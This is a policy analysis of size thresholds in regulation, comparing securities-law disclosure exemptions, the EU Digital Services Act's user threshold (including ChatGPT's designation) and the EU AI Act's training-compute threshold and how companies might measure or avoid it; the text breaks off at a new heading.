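5. *Work out what shrinking costs that company.* Ewens and colleagues take a formula from earlier finance research for the value a company loses by carrying too much debt. For a given company, the loss grows with the square of the distortion, so shrinking by 20% costs four times as much as shrinking by 10%.
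6. *Set the two costs equal.* The marginal company is indifferent between shrinking and complying, so the rule must cost it as much as shrinking does.

The formula in step 4 comes from the area of a triangle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each $1 million of float near the line normally contains 10 companies, and that every company with a natural float between $75 million and $95 million shrinks to just under $75 million. The number of companies below $75 million is then 200 too high, and this excess falls steadily to zero at $95 million. The triangle's area is half of 200 times 20, or 2,000, and √(2 × 2,000 / 10) is 20, the distance in millions of dollars. A researcher who could see only the curves would therefore conclude that the marginal company has a natural float of $95 million.

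Share prices move, so cautious companies aim well below the $75 million line. As a result, there is no neat spike just below it, which would have been simpler to count. To correct for companies that can't adjust at all, the full method divides the area by the share of companies that can.

The real marginal company at this threshold also had a natural float of about $95 million. Shrinking to $75 million would raise its debt ratio by 10.8 percentage points, at a cost of about $122,000 a year. Ewens and colleagues repeated the analysis at two other thresholds. The last column of the table below shows the present value of each annual cost, assuming the cost is permanent and using their discount rate of 7%.

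| Line | What a company avoids by staying below | Natural float of the marginal company | Annual cost of the rules | Value of all future costs, as a share of float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million (until 2008) | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 | 1.4% |
| $75 million | Section 404 and earlier filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 | 1.8% |
| $700 million | Loss of emerging growth status | $838 million | $713,000 | 1.2% |

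The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), gives the same range of 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. Its headline figure is that the rules together cost the median US public company 4.3% of market value.

That headline figure is less certain than the others because Ewens and colleagues extrapolated it from a larger company's costs instead of observing the median company avoid disclosure. In the 2022 draft, which put the figure at 4.1%, the median company had a float of $102 million. They started from the $713,000 that the rules cost a company with a float of $838 million and scaled it down with a power formula like the one above, which gives $293,000 a year for the median company. A different power would change the result, and under other assumptions the published estimate ranges from 2.1% to 6.3%.

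The bunching method's main advantage is that it doesn't rely on asking companies what a rule costs them. When the SEC was planning earlier filing deadlines in 2002, companies with a float of about $75 million estimated the cost at anywhere from $12,500 to $5 million. In a later SEC survey, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median section 404 cost of $510,000, over four times the bunching estimate for the company at $95 million.

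Exaggeration is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that bunching measures a *net* cost. If a clean auditor's report lets a company raise money more cheaply, the company subtracts that benefit before deciding whether to avoid the rule. The estimate also includes costs that companies aren't billed for, such as revealing something useful to competitors. It leaves out whatever the public gains from disclosure, so a company's willingness to pay $122,000 to escape a rule doesn't show whether the rule is worth having.

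These costs also do not seem to have kept many companies off the stock market. Ewens and colleagues calculate that abolishing Sarbanes-Oxley would have raised the yearly chance that a venture-backed company goes public from 0.95% to only 0.96%, since many of these companies were small enough to be exempt. Abolishing every rule they studied would have raised it to 1.4%, and that increase accounts for only 7.4% of the fall in listings since 2000.

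### France's 50-employee line

Avoidance is more harmful when the only way to stay small is to employ fewer people. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimates that the cost of crossing this threshold was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

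Garicano and colleagues' main estimate of the loss to the economy is 3.4% of GDP. A productive firm that stops at 49 employees leaves workers and customers to less productive firms. The estimated loss falls to 1.3% if wages can adjust freely. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the loss at below 1% with flexible wages and above 5% when wages couldn't fall. In that version, workers were the main losers, while small firms gained because the rules held back their larger competitors.

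The French laws do much more than require disclosure, so the 3.4% isn't an estimate of what an AI reporting threshold would do. The comparison is still useful for showing how the type of cost affects a firm's incentive to limit its growth. A tax on labour grows with every person a firm hires, and many firms are close to 50 employees. A reporting duty with a mostly fixed cost gives a firm less reason to limit its growth once it is well past the threshold.

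### What investors lose when small companies are exempt

If the auditor's report protects investors, exempt companies should make more accounting errors. The usual measure is the *restatement*, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. GAO reproduces SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 on the share of companies that made a material restatement each year. Emerging growth companies had the highest rate, at 4.0%. The rate for other exempt companies was 2.5%, slightly below the 2.7% for mid-sized companies that needed the auditor's report. The rate for the largest companies was 1.5%.

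Restatement rates are weak evidence that the $75 million exemption did no harm and that the JOBS Act exemption did. The JOBS Act exemption covers emerging growth companies, which are young, and young companies may make more mistakes with or without an auditor's report. Restatements also reflect only the errors that someone found. Without an outsider testing its controls, an exempt company may make more errors and correct fewer of them.

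Other evidence suggests some loss. Exempt companies made 62% of all restatements in 2023. GAO also examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 and found that 73% of the exempt companies reported both ineffective controls and serious specific weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. With only 100 cases, that difference could be due to chance.

Auditors often miss problems with a company's controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to restate their accounts. Auditors had criticised the controls of 34% of them before the problem became public. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only afterwards. Exempting a company therefore deprives investors of a warning they would have received in about a third of the cases that end in a restatement.

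Investors seem to pay less for shares in companies that disclose less. Several studies in GAO's review find that emerging growth companies sell their shares at a deeper discount when they first list, and that the gap between buying and selling prices is wider afterwards. Both are signs that buyers are less sure what the shares are worth. An exemption can save a company audit fees but make it more expensive to raise money.

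Iliev found that complying with section 404 made reported earnings more conservative but reduced the market value of small companies overall. Because shareholders both pay for the audit and benefit from it, the drop in value suggests that the costs to them exceeded the benefits in the expensive early years. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the research, concluded that financial reporting had probably improved since the act, but found only weak evidence that the act was the cause. It called research on the act's net effect on social welfare inconclusive.

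So economists have measured the costs of this rule much better than its benefits, even with two decades of accounts from thousands of companies. In the earlier model of when a duty is worthwhile, *F* and *c* are roughly known, but *b* is still disputed. AI regulators should expect the same position for a long time.

### What carries over to AI

Disclosure rules would probably cost larger AI developers a smaller share of their revenue than smaller ones, as securities rules do for public companies. Writing a safety framework or setting up an incident-reporting system involves the same kind of work as documenting financial controls, and a larger developer needs more of it, but not in proportion to its revenue. The dollar amounts from securities law can't be used to estimate AI costs, because auditors have standard procedures for testing financial controls and nobody has equally settled ones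 for testing a model. Audit-fee increases shrank after the first years, which is encouraging for AI rules, provided that regulators simplify their requirements as they learn which ones are useful.

Avoidance should be a smaller problem in AI than in these studies. Even listed companies avoided disclosure only when they were near the threshold. The marginal companies in the table were between 8% and 27% above their thresholds, and larger ones complied. Suppose an AI law applies above $500 million in revenue, complying costs $2 million a year, and a developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue. The developer would give up at most $10 million of revenue to avoid the law, so it would comply if it could earn $510 million or more. The leading laboratories earn far more than that. Developers further above the threshold would also avoid the law if publication exposed valuable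 secrets or embarrassing test results.

The choice of measure also affects how easily companies can avoid disclosure duties. A company can lower its float by borrowing money to buy back shares, without losing any customers. Ewens and colleagues consider revenue much harder to manipulate. A developer that deliberately earned less would usually give up the growth its investors paid for.

The bunching method is of little use for AI because it needs a smooth curve made from many companies, and only a handful of developers train the most capable models. If two of them reported revenue just under a threshold, no statistical test could tell avoidance from coincidence. A regulator would have to examine their accounts and decisions.

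Exemptions for small companies in securities law differ from those for small AI developers mainly in who bears the risk. Someone who buys shares in an exempt company can find out that it is exempt, and can pay less for the shares or buy something else. This gives exempt companies some reason to disclose voluntarily. A person harmed by a cyberattack that used a small developer's model never dealt with the developer and had no chance to demand a discount, so market pressure will do less to make exempt AI developers disclose.

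This difference also weakens an argument the SEC makes for its 2026 proposal, that the companies still covered would be less than a fifth of the total but would hold the vast majority of the stock market's value. Georgiev objects that securities law protects investors in each company, not in the market as a whole. The SEC has a point for investors with diversified holdings, though, because a company with a small share of the market's value can cost them only a small share of their money. The same reasoning doesn't support an AI law that covers only a few developers with most of the industry's revenue, because a model can do more damage than its developer is worth.

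## The EU Digital Services Act: a threshold based on users

The Digital Services Act, which the European Union adopted in 2022, measures a company's size by its number of users rather than its finances. It covers online services that carry or host other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Lawmakers did not write it with chatbots in mind, because they finished it just before ChatGPT came out. But in August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, put ChatGPT in the Act's most demanding tier, so the Act is now a useful test of how a user threshold works for an AI developer.

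### The tiers

The Act's duties build up in layers. Every intermediary, even an internet provider, has a few basic duties, such as naming a contact point for the authorities. A service that hosts content must also let people report illegal material. Online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, have further duties, such as letting users contest the removal of a post. The top layer covers "very large" online platforms and search engines, which average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

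The Act exempts small firms from some duties, but it defines them by staff and finances rather than users. A firm with fewer than 50 employees, and with turnover or a balance sheet of at most €10 million, is exempt from yearly reports on content moderation and from most of the duties specific to online platforms. It loses these exemptions if the Commission designates its service as very large. A platform with 20 employees and 50 million EU users would therefore have all the duties of a very large platform.

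So the Act uses staff and turnover as a proxy for the cost premise of the argument for size-based disclosure, and the number of users as a proxy for the harm premise. When the two measures conflict, the Act goes by the number of users.

Most of what the top tier adds is disclosure or outside checking. The main duties, in the text of the Act from the Council of the EU, are these:

| Duty | What the provider does | Who sees the result |
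|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assesses how its service could spread illegal content or harm minors, health, elections or public security | Regulators, then the public |
| Independent audit | Has an outside auditor check its compliance and give a positive or negative opinion | Regulators, then the public |
| Advertising archive | Lists the advertisements it shows, who paid for them and whom they targeted | The public |
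| Researcher access | Supplies data for studies of risks to society | Approved researchers |

A wider group of researchers may also collect publicly visible data from the service. To fund its supervision, the Commission charges each provider a yearly fee that rises with the number of EU users and is capped at a level that takes account of what the provider can afford.

These duties go beyond disclosure because a provider must also reduce the risks it finds. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

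### Why the Act ties duties to reach

EU lawmakers explained the threshold in the Act's recitals, the numbered statements that come before its rules. They wrote that once a service reaches a significant share of the EU's population, its risks may have a "disproportionate impact". They chose 45 million users because that is about 10% of the population.

Taken literally, this claim is stronger than the harm premise, which requires only that total harm rise with size. A disproportionate impact means that harm per user rises too. There is a decent argument that this happens on a social network. Among *n* users there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who could pass a harmful post between them, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the pairs. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, since its users mostly don't see one another's conversations. A fault in the model can affect all of them at once, but that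 only makes harm proportional to the number of users.

Tying the threshold to population also helps answer the objection that thresholds go out of date. The price of computing power falls quickly, while the EU's population barely changes, and the Commission can adjust the threshold if the population does change.

### How a service enters the top tier

1. *The provider publishes its count.* Every six months, platforms and search engines publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU over the previous six months. A recipient only has to see content on the service, and need not post or buy anything.
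2. *The Commission decides.* It checks the count against 45 million, and it also has to decide whether the service is a platform or a search engine in the Act's sense. If it doubts the count, it can use other information.
3. *The duties begin.* The provider has four months from notification to comply.
4. *The provider may sue.* It can ask the EU's General Court to annul the designation, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

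Averaging users over six months rules out one of the tactics US companies used to escape the auditor's report, having a low share price on the single day it was measured. A platform that shed users to stay under 45 million would have to keep them away for months and would lose their business. Arguing about who counts as a user costs much less, and the disputes have been about that question.

### Disputes over counting

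The messaging app Telegram came closest to the threshold of 45 million EU users without crossing it. It reported 41 million for the six months to February 2024, according to Cyprus Mail (2024). That August, it said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". Mezha (2024) reported that officials considered not giving a number a breach of the Act in itself, and the Commission's research centre began its own estimate of Telegram's users.

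In February 2025, Telegram gave the Commission a more detailed breakdown, which counted only its open channels. The Commission's spokesman then said that Telegram "confirms that they are below the threshold", quoted in The Star's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million* (2025). The Commission had earlier told the European Parliament that Belgium supervises Telegram because its legal representative is there.

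Leaving out private chats follows from the Act's definition of a platform, which requires spreading content to the public. Likewise, the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to large audiences, and left private messages outside the designation (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). The vague wording is harder to defend, since outsiders can't tell from it whether a service is approaching the threshold. Such wording is still in use. The chat service Discord (2026) described its user count for the second half of 2025 only as "well below 45 million".

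The gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users in 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), which put it in the top tier by only 1.6 million. But a few firms near the threshold can't show whether firms in general are avoiding it.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, had a more basic disagreement with the Commission, over which users to count. Zalando sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, and the Act treats only the hosting as platform activity. More than 83 million people a month used the site. Zalando estimated that only about 30 million of them should count, based on the share of its sales value that came from other sellers.

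The General Court rejected this argument in September 2025. People can look at outside sellers' listings without buying anything, so sales are a poor measure of how many people saw them. Some products had a single page for both Zalando and the other sellers, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Since Zalando couldn't separate the visitors who had seen outside sellers' listings from those who hadn't, the Commission could count all 83 million, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025).

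Under the ruling, a provider may count only the relevant users if it can reliably separate them from the rest. Otherwise it must count everyone. This is a sensible rule to copy, because it holds the provider responsible for poor measurement, and only the provider can improve the data. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) summarises the six grounds of Zalando's appeal, one of which is that the ruling reverses the burden of proof.

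Zalando also complained to Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method makes the law uneven. The complaint has merit. The Act lets the Commission set a method, but the Commission hadn't done so when the court ruled, and the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) observes that different providers' counts are therefore not necessarily comparable. The court answered that each provider must choose a reliable method that doesn't underestimate. Inconsistent methods could determine whether a service with a count of 41 million meets the threshold, though they hardly matter for a service at four times the threshold.

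Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that its shop creates no systemic risk because it sells goods and doesn't spread opinions, as eucrim's *GC* reports. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It accepted that the duties may be expensive and interfere with the freedom to run a business, but found the interference justified. Classifying platforms by their number of users was "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", since a platform with over 45 million users may expose a great many people to illegal content, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025). Amazon intended to appeal, SpaceDaily reported.

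The judgment helps lawmakers who want a simple size threshold, but it is weak evidence that the threshold is a good one. The court gave the legislature broad discretion and checked only for obvious mistakes, so it did not examine whether a platform with 50 million users does more harm than one with 40 million.

### ChatGPT's designation

OpenAI publishes an EU user count for ChatGPT search, which looks things up on the web. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

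| Count | Average monthly EU users | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as of October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| Published in April 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

ChatGPT search went from just under the user threshold in one report to nearly three times the threshold in the next. OpenAI published the later figure, 120.4 million monthly users, on October 22, 2025, and the Commission began assessing it, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026. It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and the extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the European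 Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

During those ten months, the open question was whether ChatGPT counted as a search engine; nobody disputed its number of users. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (February 2026) argued that the Commission should focus on what ChatGPT does for its users and treat it as a search engine despite this difference. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

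Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given it a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for content. Stan also reads the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not the conversational part.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less sure of that limit. They agree that search users are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, and that most people know it as a chatbot. But the Act requires a provider to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and they think these could include the chat function. Even if they don't, they argue, the assessment would have to cover how the model selects and cites its sources. Their reading seems more practical, since the same model writes the answers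 whether or not it has searched the web. The Commission's supervision in 2027 should show which reading it follows.

OpenAI will also have to open an advertising archive. It announced advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe only weeks before the designation. Researchers will be able to request data from the company. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite as a precedent the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which is using its access to Google's data to investigate whether AI summaries in search results take readers away from news sites. A developer would be unlikely to publish that kind of information voluntarily, so researcher access may be more useful than the developer's own reports.

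A chatbot can also come under the Act by being part of a service that has enough users. The social network X is a very large platform, and The Irish Times reports that its chatbot, Grok, is already under investigation. Grok did not need 45 million users of its own to be investigated. But a popular chatbot that has no search function and isn't part of a designated service might fall outside the top tier, however many people use it.

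### How well users work as a measure

A user count is a good proxy for the expected harm of the kinds the Act mainly addresses. Suppose each of *N* users has a yearly chance *p* of suffering a harm of size *h*, such as a fraud or bad medical advice. The expected yearly harm is then *N* × *p* × *h*, which doubles when the number of users doubles. The user count doesn't measure *p*, which can differ greatly between services. Risk assessments and audits are meant to provide that information.

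User counts are a worse guide to what a provider can afford. Wikipedia is a designated platform, although a charity runs it and most of its money comes from donations. Many chatbot users may also pay nothing. An AI law that relied on user counts alone would therefore need another way to keep costs bearable, such as the Act's cap on its fee.

The bigger weakness concerns harms that need only one user. Let *q* be the yearly chance that any given user succeeds in turning a model to a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one attack among *N* independent users is

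P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If *q* is one in a million, an invented figure, then *P* is about 10% with 100,000 users, 63% with 1 million and over 99% with 5 million, which is a ninth of the users a service needs to enter the Act's top tier. More users would mean more attacks after the first, but if one attack is bad enough, a threshold of 45 million is much too high. Lowering it to 100,000 would cover many harmless services, because *q* depends on what the model can do, which the number of users doesn't measure.

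The Act also counts the users of a service, not of a model. If a developer sells access to its model through a thousand other companies' apps, each app has its own count, and all of them may fall below the threshold. Nobody can reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download and run privately.

The duties also start late. ChatGPT search averaged 120.4 million users over the six months to September 2025, and its top-tier duties start about 15 months after that period ended. Some of the delay came from a one-off argument about categories, and the next chatbot should go through the process faster. But any user threshold applies only after release, when people are already exposed.

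A model that only its developer's staff can use has no public users. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work over the risks of its unreleased model Astra. ChatGPT search already had well over three times as many European users as the Act's threshold, but Astra, the more dangerous system, would have added none to that count.

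## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold with relief for small firms

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, avoids the delays of a user threshold by measuring training compute instead. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks well, apply to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These duties fall on the *provider*, which is whoever develops a model (or has one developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider's revenue and staff numbers matter only for a separate set of concessions to small firms.

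### Two tiers of duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Only the summary has to be public. Giving documentation to regulators and business customers is close to the confidential reporting that Toner and Fist suggested as a first step.

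These duties begin at a low level of compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech, for example, is too narrow to count, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

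The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as dangers to public health or security.

| Training compute | Usual status | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None under these rules |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | Documentation, information for business customers, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
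| Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission, testing the model, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft or attack |

The duties to reduce risks and secure the model go beyond disclosure. Providers that release a model free of charge under an open-source licence don't have to supply the documentation or the information for business customers, unless the model poses systemic risk.

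The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order a recall. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

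### How a model enters or leaves the upper tier

The Act places a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is a proxy for those capabilities, and a provider may try to show that its model lacks them despite meeting the compute threshold.

Before the main training run, the provider estimates how much compute it will use. If the figure is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission of the figure and how it reached it. With the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its main evidence would be actual or forecast benchmark scores. The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties stop, but the provider must notify again if the facts change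 substantially.

A provider can't win this argument by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk and that the provider must keep managing it. This is sensible, because a provider that won an exemption this way would no longer have to show that the safeguards worked.

The timing makes the argument hard to win. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that a provider notifying before training has no model to test. It can only compare its plans with existing models.

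The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the data set, the compute used and the types of input and output, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The Act's annex adds test results and reach, including the number of registered end users. It presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

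That figure is far below the 45 million in the Digital Services Act, but it counts businesses, each of which may serve thousands of people. Reaching it doesn't automatically put a model in the upper tier. A designated provider's duties start when the Commission notifies it, and after six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

Designation lets the Commission cover capable models trained with less compute than the threshold. But providers of these models don't have to notify anyone, so the Commission or the panel must find the models.

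The Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, by a delegated act. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law, and the European Parliament or the Council can block it. Changing the threshold therefore doesn't require a new law, which partly answers the objection that thresholds go out of date.

### Relief for small firms

The EU classes a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The original Act gave these firms simpler documentation forms, quality-management duties scaled to their size and lower maximum fines for many offences. It also gave them priority access to "sandboxes", where firms can test AI products under a regulator's supervision.

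In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending much of this relief to "small mid-caps" in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A Commission recommendation from earlier that year defines small mid-caps as firms too large to count as medium-sized that have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the extension and took effect on July 27, 2026.

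The relief mostly changes how firms show that they comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that many substantive requirements remain. The simpler forms and lighter quality management are in a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, a recital in the original Act says that compliance should take account of a provider's size and that small and medium-sized firms should have simplified ways to comply.

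None of the changes White & Case lists alters the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the core duties above it. A firm with 40 employees that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, just as Google must. Such a firm is quite possible, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, which a medium-sized firm with good investors could easily afford.

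This is a reasonable way to combine the two premises. In terms of the earlier cost-benefit model, the Act treats a powerful AI model as having a large fixed harm *H*, regardless of its developer's revenue, and uses company size only to reduce the cost of complying.

The fines fit this reasoning less well. The maximum is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million, so the fixed sum applies to every provider with turnover under €500 million. A provider with turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of that. For other offences, the original Act caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the two figures, but it does not do so for these. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a fine that large is unlikely.

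The Omnibus also bans AI apps that make fake nudes of identifiable people, whatever the size of the firm that makes them, so little is lost by leaving such firms out of disclosure rules.

### What counts as training compute

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training but does not specify exactly which computations to include. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to update the released model directly and to produce any training material that depends on that model's current state. The two approaches usually, but not always, give the same result.

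| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Count | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a separate "teacher" or reward model | Leave out | Usually leave out |
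| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |

*Synthetic data* is training material that another AI model has produced. Under the guidelines, a provider that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Erben and colleagues object that human writing requires no compute from a developer, and that an auditor often can't tell which texts in a data set came from a model. But they acknowledge that the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

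In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Making the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Erben and colleagues would count both; counting only the learning would have left out over 99% of this compute.

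*Failed runs* don't count if all they produce is knowledge for the researchers. This is hard to reconcile with the rule on discarded samples, since a developer may need its failed experiments to find a good training method just as it needs the 90 bad samples to find the 10 good ones. But excluding failed runs spares the regulator from having to decide which of a company's many experiments contributed to which model.

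As a rough guide, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original model poses systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the company also takes on the upper-tier duties.

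The one-third compute limit is probably too high. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities with far less compute. According to an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and staff at Google DeepMind, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise one model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, with about a fifth of the compute used in pre-training. If another company had done this to DeepSeek's model, that company would have stayed under the one-third limit and had no duties as a provider.

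### A run that is above or below the line

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. One uses the design of the model. For a typical language model with *P* parameters that trains on *D* tokens (short pieces of text),

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it. Generating text requires only the processing, so it takes about 2 × *P* operations per token.

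The other way uses the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran in seconds, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13 = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The second gives the same result if the developer used 4,000 chips for 61 days and each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second.

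Now suppose 3 trillion of the tokens are synthetic. A separate model with 200 billion parameters generated 6 trillion tokens, and the developer discarded the worse half. Generating all 6 trillion took 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

| Counting rule | Compute for synthetic data | Total | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out reusable synthetic data (Erben and colleagues) | 0 | 8.4 × 10^24 | Below |
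| Count only the tokens the developer kept | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Count all private synthetic data (the guidelines) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 | Above |
| The guidelines, if the developer publishes all the data | 0 | 8.4 × 10^24 | Below |

The model is the same in all four rows. Synthetic data on this scale is plausible. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case.

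Measurement error also matters near the threshold. The guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a provider could report 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.09 × 10^25. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They consider this tolerable because compute thresholds usually differ by factors of ten. It is tolerable for a model at 10^26 FLOP, but a small firm at 9 × 10^24 may not be able to tell from its estimate whether it needs to hire a compliance team.

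### Checking and gaming the count

The simplest check is to require both estimates from a provider and see whether they agree. The Commission can already demand the figures behind them. It could also compare the estimates with the provider's energy use or the model's test results. A model that performs much better than its declared compute would predict is worth investigating, although a clever training method could explain the difference.

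All but the last of these checks rely on data from the provider, which could carefully falsify the figures so that they match. Records from cloud companies, which rent out chips and know who used them and for how long, would be better evidence. But Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act lets regulators demand these records, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A provider could also split its training among several cloud companies. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, which may be the most useful safeguard because large training runs involve many people.

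Providers can stay below the threshold without misreporting their compute by using *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The teacher's training doesn't count towards the student's total. Epoch AI cite an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A provider could train a teacher far above 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house and sell a student far below the threshold. The teacher might still be covered, because the guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product, but it is debatable whether distillation is such a process.

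Developers could also try to stay under the threshold by combining smaller models. If a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and joins them into one, the Commission's guidelines add the ten figures together, which puts the combined model well above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would in some cases count only the largest of the ten, but they admit that developers could use this to hide compute, so the Commission's rule is safer.

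A developer can make a model more capable without further training by giving it web search and coding tools, or by letting it work longer on each question. Neither adds to the count of training compute. When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more compute reliably meant a better model. Epoch AI argues that both are now less true, so the count is becoming a worse proxy for capability. It still considers the count useful for choosing which models to examine.

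Even with these loopholes, a developer that limits its compute to avoid the threshold usually has a weaker model than its competitors, and the leading laboratories have shown no sign of accepting that. Avoidance is more tempting for a developer whose best model would just exceed the threshold, as it was for the companies near $75 million in the securities studies.

### How many models will cross the line

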